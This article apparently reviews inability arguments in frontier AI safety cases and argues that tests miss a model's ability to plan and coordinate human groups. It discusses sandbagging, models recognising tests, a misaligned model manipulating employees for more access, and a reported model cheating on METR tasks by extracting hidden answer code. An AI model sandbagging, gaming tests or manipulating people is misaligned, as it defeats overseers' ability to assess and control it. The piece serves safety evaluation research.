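# Strategic planning and the coordination of people as untested abilities in AI safety arguments

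## What is an inability argument, and which abilities does it test?

An inability argument is a reasoned claim that an AI model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Developers use these arguments when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally without being sure how it will behave. The model's behavior matters much less if it lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. The argument addresses both the risk that a person might use the model to do harm and the risk that the model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

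Inability arguments form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where engineers traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make anyone look at the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Some critics think that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does.

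Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model shows the overall structure of an inability argument. The developer defines the scope (which model, who can use it, and with what safeguards) and then sets an objective. In their example, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The developer then argues that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm. This claim rests on test results showing that the model crosses none of several "red lines", each a level of some dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it is sound. The choice of red lines matters a great deal because the argument leaves out any ability that has no red line.

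### The steps of the argument

The structure comes from *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), which illustrates it with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for the diamond (deference). Inability requires the strictest limits on what the model can do, because it has to hold without any safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the claim to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

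Work on the argument starts with a red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker. The red team lists unacceptable outcomes and the strategies by which a model, or a person using one, might cause each of them. Because trying out these strategies would be dangerous, the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategy. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform tasks that would matter for causing severe harm. Clymer and colleagues give three examples of how to get from an outcome to a proxy task.

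| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a biological weapon with the model's help | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject correctly |
| The model acquires destructive power on its own | It survives, copies itself and earns money on the internet until it has large resources | Open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, using a browser |
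| The model steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a more powerful misaligned system | It breaks into the laboratory's servers over the network | Identify weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information |

The proxy tasks are much simpler than the strategies, because each task only has to be a step that its strategy requires. Getting rich on the internet would take a great many steps, but a model that cannot open an account will not get far. Failing the task is therefore strong evidence that the model cannot carry out the strategy, though passing it proves little. The argument weakens if the model can get around the task. For example, if a human accomplice can open the account, the model's failure to do so no longer rules out the strategy, and the red team has to list that partnership as a separate strategy and find a different task for it.

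A model can also score low because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its best performance, an effort called elicitation. Careful prompting alone sometimes raises a score sharply. Clymer and colleagues therefore require that the model still fail after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task done well. The red team can produce these examples by doing the task itself. Clymer and colleagues considered fine-tuning the best check available in 2024 but acknowledged that it could mislead. The model might be able to do the task in a way the examples do not show, the examples might be too few or too similar, or the training might not work. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training, which would be a form of sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance of a model on a test.

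The model also has to keep failing for as long as it is in use. It may learn from its work, outsiders may retrain it if they can access its weights, and programmers keep improving the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The developer can therefore show a margin of safety. Evaluators give the model easier versions of the dangerous task, and if it manages only the easiest, it can improve somewhat before it can do the dangerous one. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. Once a model has used up those allowances, its developer must write a new case.

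Clymer and colleagues admit that the red team will miss some strategies, and that users or the model might think of better ones. They briefly suggest that developers could evaluate the model's planning capabilities to argue that it is unlikely to devise a strategy the red team overlooked. Planning therefore appears in the paper that founded the method, but as a safeguard against gaps in the red team's work, and none of the three example tasks measures it. Clymer and colleagues also consider many AI systems acting together, and propose measuring how the quality of the systems' research changes as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They mention in a footnote that a model might collaborate with human bad actors, but their account of dangerous capability evaluations contains no test of how well the model would organize those people.

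### From a cyber risk to a score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the method in detail for one field, cyberattacks. The template leads from an objective that can't be tested directly to results that anyone can check.

The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "Technical Non-Expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that cannot enable the basic attacks is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere.

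Next the developer turns the risk model into two sets of tasks, one for discovering weaknesses and another for exploiting them. Both sets consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to get into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Grading is simple because it only requires checking whether the solver has the string. A discovery task might be to identify which file of a program contains a flaw, and then which lines.

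To interpret a model's raw score, evaluators need to know how people do on the same tasks. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical background to a well-resourced nation state, and sets score thresholds to match. In the worked example, the model fails the safety test if it raises the Technical Non-Expert to the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Evaluators can let the model attempt the tasks alone or with some human guidance. They can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model.

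Goemans and colleagues then note that a low score could also mean that the evaluators did too little elicitation or that the model sandbagged. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker, because a nation state would try harder than an amateur to get the most out of a model. The researchers judged sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, but confidence on that point has since weakened. In its *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its own models, the AI company Anthropic lists as one limit of its reasoning that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

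The template tests whether a solver can read code, spot a flaw and turn it into a working attack. Harder challenges combine several of these steps, so they require some planning. But each challenge has a fixed goal and an answer that a machine can check. The solver doesn't have to choose among distant goals, divide the work among people with different skills, or keep those people working after a setback.

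The template does touch on organization when it describes attackers. The Technical Non-Expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks. A moderately resourced nation state employs many people with expertise in every branch of the field and spends $1 million to $10 million and several months on an operation. Somebody has to direct those people, but the definitions cover expertise, money, time and tools, not the quality of the direction. This omission also somewhat weakens the rule of testing the easiest attacks first. The rule works if a harder attack requires everything an easier one does and more. It works less well for a group with good hackers and bad management, because a model could help that group with management without being able to hack at all.

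Goemans and colleagues warned that scores on their separate tasks may not add up to real-world capability, because abilities interact. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), performance on proxy tasks also does not always predict outcomes in real decisions, especially when humans and AI systems work together.

### Inability claims in 2026

Most developers' safety policies contain this reasoning implicitly. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results with them, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents. Google DeepMind published an explicit case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

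*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about four person-months on that case. Their most telling objection was to the claim that a model would "need" exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes. In 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. They do not show that a misaligned model would get past the same controls, but they do undermine the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A model could therefore fail a stealth test and still be able to cause severe harm.

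Buhl and colleagues predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones could not, as models crossed successive thresholds. That has partly happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the company now relies on safeguards against that danger. It still makes an inability claim about the next level of danger, saying that the model falls short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its successor, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that the company's methods would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

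Some specialists would now drop inability arguments altogether. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a strong case for removing them from one safety case that also relies on control measures. The UK government's AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds, but it expects later safety cases to keep using some claims about what a model cannot do. For example, a developer who relies on monitoring still has to argue that the model cannot evade the monitors. Gaps in the tests can therefore remain a problem even after developers turn to safeguards.

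### The ability to lead

The threshold for "rare expert talent" and the capture-the-flag challenge both treat the danger as a model supplying knowledge or technical skill that people lack. But groups can also lack the ability to plan and coordinate. A large undertaking needs campaign planning, which means choosing and ordering many steps towards a distant goal and revising them when something goes wrong. It also needs organizational coordination, which means assigning roles, managing how one person's work depends on another's, and keeping everyone committed to the same goal. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) brings some of this into safety cases by including strategic planning among the abilities whose absence would count as evidence of safety.

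A group may already have scientists or programmers but be held back because it lacks a workable plan and anyone who can keep its members together. A model that failed every technical proxy task might still provide both. Even if the developer ran each test properly, it could not conclude that the model is unable to contribute to a catastrophe. How serious this gap is depends on how much a leader changes what a group of capable people can achieve, and on how well an AI model can do a leader's work.

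## What does a leader add that a technical expert does not?

A technical expert gives a group a skill it lacks, while a leader changes how much the group achieves with the skills it already has. The leadership contribution is how much a group's results depend on who leads it when the members' skills stay the same. Many leaders are also experts, and many train their people, so the same leader often provides both kinds of help.

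### The parts of a leader's work

Suppose a street festival depends on eight people: a stage builder, an electrician, a sound engineer, a caterer, a first-aider, a driver, a singer and someone who gets the permit from the town. The electrician cannot wire the stage until the builder has put it up. The caterer and the sound engineer need the same power supply. The singer and the sound engineer have to be there at the same time. The festival could still go wrong even if all eight were excellent at their jobs, because each of these problems involves more than one person's job.

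Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If no activity affects any other, there is nothing to coordinate. They list common types of dependency and the ways people handle them:

- Several activities may need the same limited resource, such as money or a machine, and someone has to decide who gets it. Assigning tasks is a special case, in which the scarce resource is people's time.
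- One activity may produce what another needs. The producer has to finish first, the result has to reach the next person, and that person has to be able to use it.
- Some activities must happen at the same time, and others must not.
- Several activities may be pieces of one larger goal. Someone has to choose the goal and break it into pieces, though sometimes people notice that what they are already doing could add up to a new goal.

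Malone and Crowston remark that people notice coordination mostly when it is missing, for example when their plane sits on the runway because the airline cannot find a gate. They call their field "coordination theory" with some hesitation, since in 1994 it consisted of analogies, scattered results and partial frameworks. The theory is more useful for describing coordination than for making predictions about it.

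The vocabulary applies to computers as well as people, but it is less useful for explaining why people stay with a project. A programmer controls the incentives of a program's parts, but people have complicated motives and emotions, and understanding these is usually an important part of coordinating people. Research on teams covers motives and emotions more fully. In 2001 Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro published a framework of ten team processes in three groups. Between periods of work, a team analyzes its mission, sets goals and makes plans, including plans for what might go wrong. During the work, its members track their progress, monitor their resources and surroundings, help each other and synchronize their actions. Throughout, they manage conflict, keep up motivation and confidence, and cope with stress and frustration.

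Mathieu, Luciano and colleagues (2020), in *The Development and Construct Validity of a Team Processes Survey Measure*, turned the framework into a questionnaire and tested it with data from more than 700 teams. The answers largely fitted the ten processes and three groups. This is some evidence that researchers can observe the parts separately, and that a team might plan well but handle conflict badly. But the evidence comes mainly from team members' own ratings. Of 29 earlier studies that measured parts of the framework, 23 surveyed team members. People who know that their team is succeeding may well rate its planning more highly.

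These processes belong to the whole team, and members can carry out many of them without a leader. In *Team leadership*, Zaccaro, Rittman and Marks (2001) therefore describe the leader's job as doing, or getting others to do, whatever the group is not handling adequately. A team that motivates itself may need a leader only to get it equipment. Leadership matters most when someone has to choose between several possible courses of action, and it is unnecessary when the situation allows only one.

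Zaccaro and colleagues warn that the claim that leaders matter becomes circular, and therefore empty, if whatever a leader does counts as good leadership whenever the group succeeds. They reply that the task, the setting and the members determine which actions should help, so researchers can predict which actions will help, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong. They also accept that members' skills probably explain a large part of a team's success, and that a good leader can fail with the wrong people or too few resources.

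Both lines of research fit a list of six parts.

| Part | Example at the festival | Related ideas in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and plan | Choosing one day over a whole weekend, with a fallback for rain | Goal selection, mission analysis, planning |
| Dividing work into roles | Making power and sound separate jobs | Goal decomposition |
| Matching people to roles | Giving the permit to someone who knows the town hall | Task assignment |
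| Passing information | Telling the electrician that the stage is up | Notification, transfer, usability |
| Sustaining commitment | Settling a quarrel between the caterer and the singer | Conflict management, motivation |
| Noticing and repairing failures | Finding a second van when the first breaks down | Monitoring, backup |

An observer could record each of these without testing anyone's technical skill. A leader could also be good at some and poor at others. For example, an excellent plan can fail because nobody checks whether people are following it.

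### How much one coordinator can change

Repairing failures is the easiest part to quantify. Suppose each of the eight people delivers with probability 0.9, their failures are independent, and the festival can go ahead only if all eight deliver. The chance that it goes ahead is then 0.9^8, or about 0.43, even though each person is fairly reliable.

Now add a coordinator who cannot do any of the eight jobs. The coordinator keeps calling everyone, catches 80% of the failures in time, and finds a replacement who is just as reliable as the original person. A part now gets done if the first person delivers, or if that person fails, the coordinator notices and the replacement delivers:

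0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972

With the coordinator, the chance that all eight parts get done is 0.972^8, or about 0.80, nearly double the 0.43 without one. Replacing one of the eight people with a flawless expert instead would raise the chance only to 0.48. The group would need six flawless experts to do as well without the coordinator.

No test of an individual's skill would show this gain, because the original eight people are exactly as reliable as before and the coordinator would fail a test in wiring, cooking or first aid.

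The gain is so large because every part of the festival is essential. If the festival were a market with eight separate stalls, the coordinator would raise the average number of open stalls from 7.2 to about 7.8, a gain of only 8%. The size of the gain also depends on the number of essential parts.

| Essential parts | Chance of success without coordinator | Chance of success with coordinator |
|---|---|---|
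| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The example's assumptions favor the coordinator. A storm could stop all eight people at once, which calling a replacement would not fix, and some jobs have no replacement at short notice. A coordinator who catches only 40% of the failures raises the festival's chance of success to 0.59. The coordinator can also fail. Malone and Crowston report models in which centralized arrangements cost less to run than a decentralized market but are more vulnerable when one component breaks down. If the group cannot work at all without its coordinator, and the coordinator is available only 90% of the time, the chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

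Coordination also takes time and money, and more of it is not always worth the cost. Malone and Crowston compare a fall in that cost to the arrival of trains and cars. People first used them in place of horses, then traveled more, and eventually built suburbs that depended on cheap travel. Cheaper coordination might first replace some managers, then lead people to coordinate more, and finally make new kinds of organization practical. One company used computer conferencing to help remove a layer of middle managers, but several years later it had created almost as many new staff positions. Malone and Crowston also pass on a speculation about "overnight armies" of thousands of people who meet online for a few hours or days to solve one problem. On this reasoning, an AI model could make a difference by giving cheap coordination to groups that would otherwise have none, even if it led no better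 than a good human manager.

### Measured effects in companies

Real organizations fall somewhere between the market stalls and the festival. Lazear, Shaw and Stanton studied one that resembles the stalls in *The Value of Bosses* (2012). They used daily records from a large service company, covering 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between June 2006 and May 2010. The company's identity is confidential, but the work was like that of cashiers or call center staff, with a computer timing each transaction. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same person's output under different bosses.

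Lazear and colleagues estimate that replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by about as much as adding one worker to a team of nine, or roughly 11%. They estimate that the average boss added 1.75 times as much output as the average worker. Workers with better bosses were also more likely to stay with the company.

The main objection is that these bosses did only part of a leader's work. They mostly taught and motivated people, and seldom assigned tasks or hired anyone. Team members had no obvious need to interact, so there was little to coordinate. Teaching complicates the result further because it makes workers more skilled, and the leadership contribution is meant to be measured with their skills unchanged. About a quarter of a boss's effect remained a year after the worker moved to another boss, which lasting skills or habits could explain.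 The 11% is therefore good evidence that bosses matter, but it probably mixes leadership with training and leaves out most of the gain from managing dependencies.

Lazear and colleagues also model how a boss's effect depends on team size. A boss's total effect on a team of N people is d × N^(1−θ), where d is the boss's quality and θ lies between 0 and 1. If the boss's time is like private tutoring, θ is 1 and the total effect is the same for any size of team, whereas if it is like a lecture, θ is 0 and the effect grows in proportion to the team. Human bosses have limited time for individual conversations. An AI model that can hold many conversations at once might avoid much of that limit, though Lazear and colleagues did not study this.

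In a factory, people depend on each other more. Yarn has to be in stock before a loom can run, and a broken loom holds up an order until someone repairs it. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial in large Indian textile firms, in which better management practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial in more detail and reports how the firms had fared by 2017.

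The trial involved 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai with 28 plants between them. Consultants examined the plants in the experiment for a month, scored each on 38 standard practices, such as regular maintenance and daily meetings about quality, and recommended changes. They then stayed another four months in the randomly chosen treatment plants to help managers carry out the recommendations. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% reviewed the records every day, and none had a standard way to analyze and act on them.

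Advice alone changed the plants' practices fairly little. The control plants, which received the recommendations but not the four months of help, raised their use of the practices by 12 percentage points, while the treatment plants raised theirs by 38. Output in the treatment firms rose by 9.4% relative to the control firms, as the plants scrapped less cloth and their machines stood idle less often. Productivity rose by more than output because the plants also needed less stock and less labor to mend defects. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the changes raised yearly profits by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling them.

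This trial comes closer than the study of bosses to measuring what a leader adds, because the plants already had their looms and workers. But the consultants changed a whole set of practices rather than the leader, and some of those practices, such as preventive maintenance and stock control, are technical knowledge. The firms also already knew what they wanted to make, so the trial provides little evidence about choosing a goal or bringing a new group together.

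The follow-up gives some idea of how much an individual manager matters. The treatment plants used 25% of the practices before the trial, 60% after consultants had spent months setting them up, and 46% by 2017. More than half of the dropped practices were lost because a new plant manager had arrived. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the treatment firms still had 35% higher output per worker than the control firms, but they inferred this from the number of looms per employee because they could not afford to collect full production data. They also warn that with so few firms, chance could account for some of the results.

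### The history of state weapons programs

Running a factory or a service company is very different from causing the catastrophes that safety cases consider. The closest historical evidence comes from research on why state biological weapons programs so often disappointed the governments that paid for them. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that motivation and material resources are not enough for a program to succeed. The title of the chapter on the American program describes it as "scientific progress, operational failure", and the Soviet chapter describes "failed integration". Both descriptions suggest that the programs had trouble turning the work of capable scientists into a result.

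An earlier article with the same main title, Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* in *International Security*, names factors that could help or hold back a program, including how managers organized the work, how they ran the program as a whole, and the social environment in which the scientists worked. The same factors constrained smaller efforts, including South Africa's program and that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose leader relied on recruited experts. Secrecy made the work harder by limiting how knowledge could spread. The leader of a covert group therefore has a harder job than the festival coordinator, because passing on information and finding replacements both risk exposure.

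The infectious disease physician Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, found the argument convincing. Audiences had often asked Adalja why no large biological attack had happened if making such weapons was so easy, and Adalja had never had a satisfactory answer. Poor organization and management offer part of the answer. But Adalja notes that the theory comes from just five programs: the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African ones and Aum Shinrikyo's. Because the theory was drawn from these programs, they cannot also test it independently. They differed in money, politics and time as well as in management, and nobody can rerun one of them under a better manager. The book also draws on business school case studies and research about organizations, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3*, a scholarly discussion of the book, so its agreement with management research is not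 wholly independent support for the idea that management matters.

Management is also hard to separate from expertise in this history. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary, describes the book as arguing mainly that tacit knowledge is important, meaning skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Organization matters partly because it determines whether people with such skill work together and pass it on. A leader can bring these people together but cannot make up for their absence by planning.

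## Do tests of persuasion, planning and autonomy already cover leadership?

Existing tests cover some of what a leader does. Evaluators have measured how well models change one person's mind, how long a task they can finish alone, and how well they answer questions about what other people believe. None of these tests puts a model in charge of a group.

An inability argument that rests on a technical test has three steps:

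1. Causing the harm requires a certain skill, such as finding flaws in software.
2. The model fails a test of that skill.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows only if nobody working under the model's direction could supply the missing skill. To succeed through other people, the model has to recruit them, organize them and then have them carry out the work. The chance of success by this route is

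P(recruiting) × P(organizing, once recruited) × P(execution, once organized)

A technical test of the model doesn't set an upper limit on any of the three probabilities, because recruiting and organizing are different activities from the one tested, and execution depends on the skills of the people involved. If the model is advising a group that already exists, the probability of recruiting people is 1. The product of the three may still be very small, but the risk limits in safety cases are also very small. With a 1% chance at each stage, one attempt a year would have a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is ten times the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case.

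Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue more broadly that tests can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. On one cybersecurity benchmark, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. With better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. But better elicitation would not close the gap in the argument above, because even a perfect measurement of a model's hacking ability would not show whether it could direct hackers.

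Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at finding ways to misuse it. But they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important ways. Evaluators would have to include leading a group among the ways they consider.

How much more they would have to test depends on what kind of ability leadership is. There are four positions on this, and more than one of them could be partly right:

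- Leadership reduces to persuasion, planning and an understanding of other minds, so tests of those abilities are enough.
- Leadership is a further ability that only shows in groups, so evaluators have to test groups.
- Leadership improves with general capability, so a general index of AI progress tracks it.
- Trust, law, physical presence and the risk of detection hold an AI leader back more than any lack of skill, so its skill matters less.

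### Persuasion, planning and understanding other minds

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* comes closest to building a safety case on the view that leadership reduces to simpler abilities. It considers a misaligned model, used internally by an AI company, that manipulates employees, for example into giving it more access to the company's systems. Manipulation differs from leadership because the employees do not know whose goal they are serving, while members of a group may share their leader's goal. But a model would need many of the same abilities to manipulate people as to lead them.

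The paper describes two kinds of inability argument. In a direct argument, evaluators let the model attempt whole manipulation attacks on human participants and show that it fails. The paper suggests a threshold of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To meet it, a model would have to fail about 4,600 independent attempts at a task in a row, because 0.999^4,603 is about 0.01. Each attempt needs a person, and a test of leadership would need a group. With groups of eight, one task would take almost 37,000 participants.

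An indirect argument holds that the model lacks some ability that an attack requires, and the paper lists three such abilities. Situational awareness is the model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. Strategic planning covers making plans, adapting them after setbacks, and pursuing them across separate copies of the model that share no memory. Theory of Mind is the ability to work out what people believe, want and feel, and predict what they will do. The developer tests each ability and sets the pass marks low enough to allow for later improvements to the model.

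*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* acknowledges that indirect arguments are generally weaker because they assume that the list of abilities covers every way of carrying out an attack. It also notes that strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that understands people well but plans poorly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

Both admissions matter more for leadership. If a leader needed all three abilities, the weakest would limit how well it could lead, and one low score would be enough to show that it couldn't. But one low score shows little if the abilities can stand in for one another. Other group members can also make up for what the leader lacks. For example, a model that plans badly could leave the planning to someone who does it well.

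The list also looks incomplete for leadership. The festival coordinator helped by calling everyone regularly and replacing people who dropped out. That takes persistence and good records more than persuasiveness or insight into other minds. The paper's definition of planning is broad enough to cover this work, since it includes adapting to setbacks. But the planning tests it cites are Auction Arena, a bidding game, and WebShop, a simulated online store, and neither gives the model people to keep track of.

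Much of the paper's evidence about what models cannot do is out of date. The paper, published in July 2025, reports that leading models struggled with long-term planning, and it cites measurements from when the best models could handle software tasks of about 50 minutes. Its evidence that models had only basic knowledge of their own situation and had trouble with beliefs about other people's beliefs comes from tests published in 2024. Its conclusion that developers could still rely on inability arguments about manipulation was about the models of mid-2025.

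Its evidence of what models can do is still more useful than its evidence of what they can't. If a model from 2024 could persuade people, a stronger successor probably can too, but a failure in 2024 is poor evidence about a model released in 2026.

### Persuading one person at a time

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* cites several persuasion experiments in which models were at least as persuasive as people. Salvi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did better than human opponents in 64% of structured debates when it had a little personal information about the listener. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had persuaders steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz, with money at stake for both sides, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the human persuaders.

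The result most relevant to leadership comes from Costello and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 Turbo held personalized conversations with people who believed in conspiracy theories, and their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. This is relevant because a leader also needs influence that lasts beyond the conversation.

But the experiment measured a belief, which participants could revise without giving anything up. A leader needs people to act, often repeatedly, and sometimes to make sacrifices. Phuong and colleagues (2024) did measure action, by testing whether a model could get participants to click a suspicious link or run code. But each participant had to do only one thing, immediately, and it did not depend on what anyone else did.

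One-to-one studies also leave out the relations between the people a model persuades. Suppose a model persuades the festival's caterer by promising the only power supply, then persuades the sound engineer with the same promise. The model would score well on both conversations, even though it had made the festival less likely to succeed.

A low persuasion score would not show that a model can't lead, either. A group that already agrees on a goal may need little persuading, and an unpersuasive model could still give its members a schedule and tell them when somebody falls behind.

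### Long tasks done alone

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

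1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the formula gives one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

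Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes in early 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly fifty-fold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

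The exact values are less certain than the growth. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

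The human times are uncertain too, and in the newest set of tasks most of them are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

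Even an exact time horizon would be weak evidence about leadership. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. It points out that most jobs require dealing with other people and can't be scored automatically. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks. Like a leader, a model debugging a program has to put steps in order and recover from mistakes. But it carries out every step itself, so it doesn't have to deal with people who misunderstand instructions, hide delays or quit.

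Success on checkable tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. Faisal describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. The length of real work tasks that models could complete with 80% success was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

A short time horizon would not rule out leadership, however. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Much of a coordinator's work also divides into short tasks. Calling eight people every day takes a few minutes per call, and a shared list can carry information from one call to the next. A model that could not handle a long programming task might still manage hundreds of these short exchanges. The time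 horizon does not measure how well the model would keep them consistent with one another.

### An ability that shows only in groups

Setting the existing tests beside the six parts of a leader's work makes it easier to see what they miss.

| Part of a leader's work | Closest existing test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and plan | Long tasks done alone | Choosing the goal, which comes with the task |
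| Dividing work into roles | Long tasks done alone | Pieces that somebody else has to be able to do |
| Matching people to roles | Theory of Mind questions | Judging real people's skill and reliability |
| Passing information | Theory of Mind questions | Finding out who needs to know what as the work changes |
| Sustaining commitment | One-to-one persuasion | Costs, long periods and quarrels between members |
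| Noticing and repairing failures | Long tasks done alone | Failures that other people hide or have not noticed |

These omissions support part of the view that leadership only shows in groups, because evaluators cannot observe a model settling a quarrel in a test that involves only that model. They do not show that leadership is a separate ability. Scores from tests on single models might still predict how well those models lead, just as a driving test on an empty road might predict who drives best in traffic without showing how anyone handles it.

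Researchers could test this by having several models with equal scores on persuasion, planning and Theory of Mind each lead similar groups. If some models consistently got better results, leadership would involve something that the separate tests miss. If the differences disappeared over repeated trials, the separate tests would be enough to predict how well a model leads. The study of bosses by Lazear and colleagues shows that human leaders differ in their effect on a team, but it did not measure the bosses' own abilities, so it cannot show whether testing the bosses individually would have predicted those differences.

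Until someone has done such a comparison, a developer whose safety case uses separate tests to claim that a model can't lead people has to show that those tests predict leadership. A critic who says only that the tests might miss something has found a gap in that argument, but hasn't shown that any model could lead people despite failing the tests.

### General capability as a substitute for a leadership test

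A developer might skip the separate tests and rely on a general measure. Many abilities improve together as models advance, and leadership, including the ability to work in a team, could be one of them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If leadership rose with this index, evaluators could estimate a model's leadership from its score, without recruiting groups.

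The index's overall score already hides differences between abilities that are easier to measure than leadership. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

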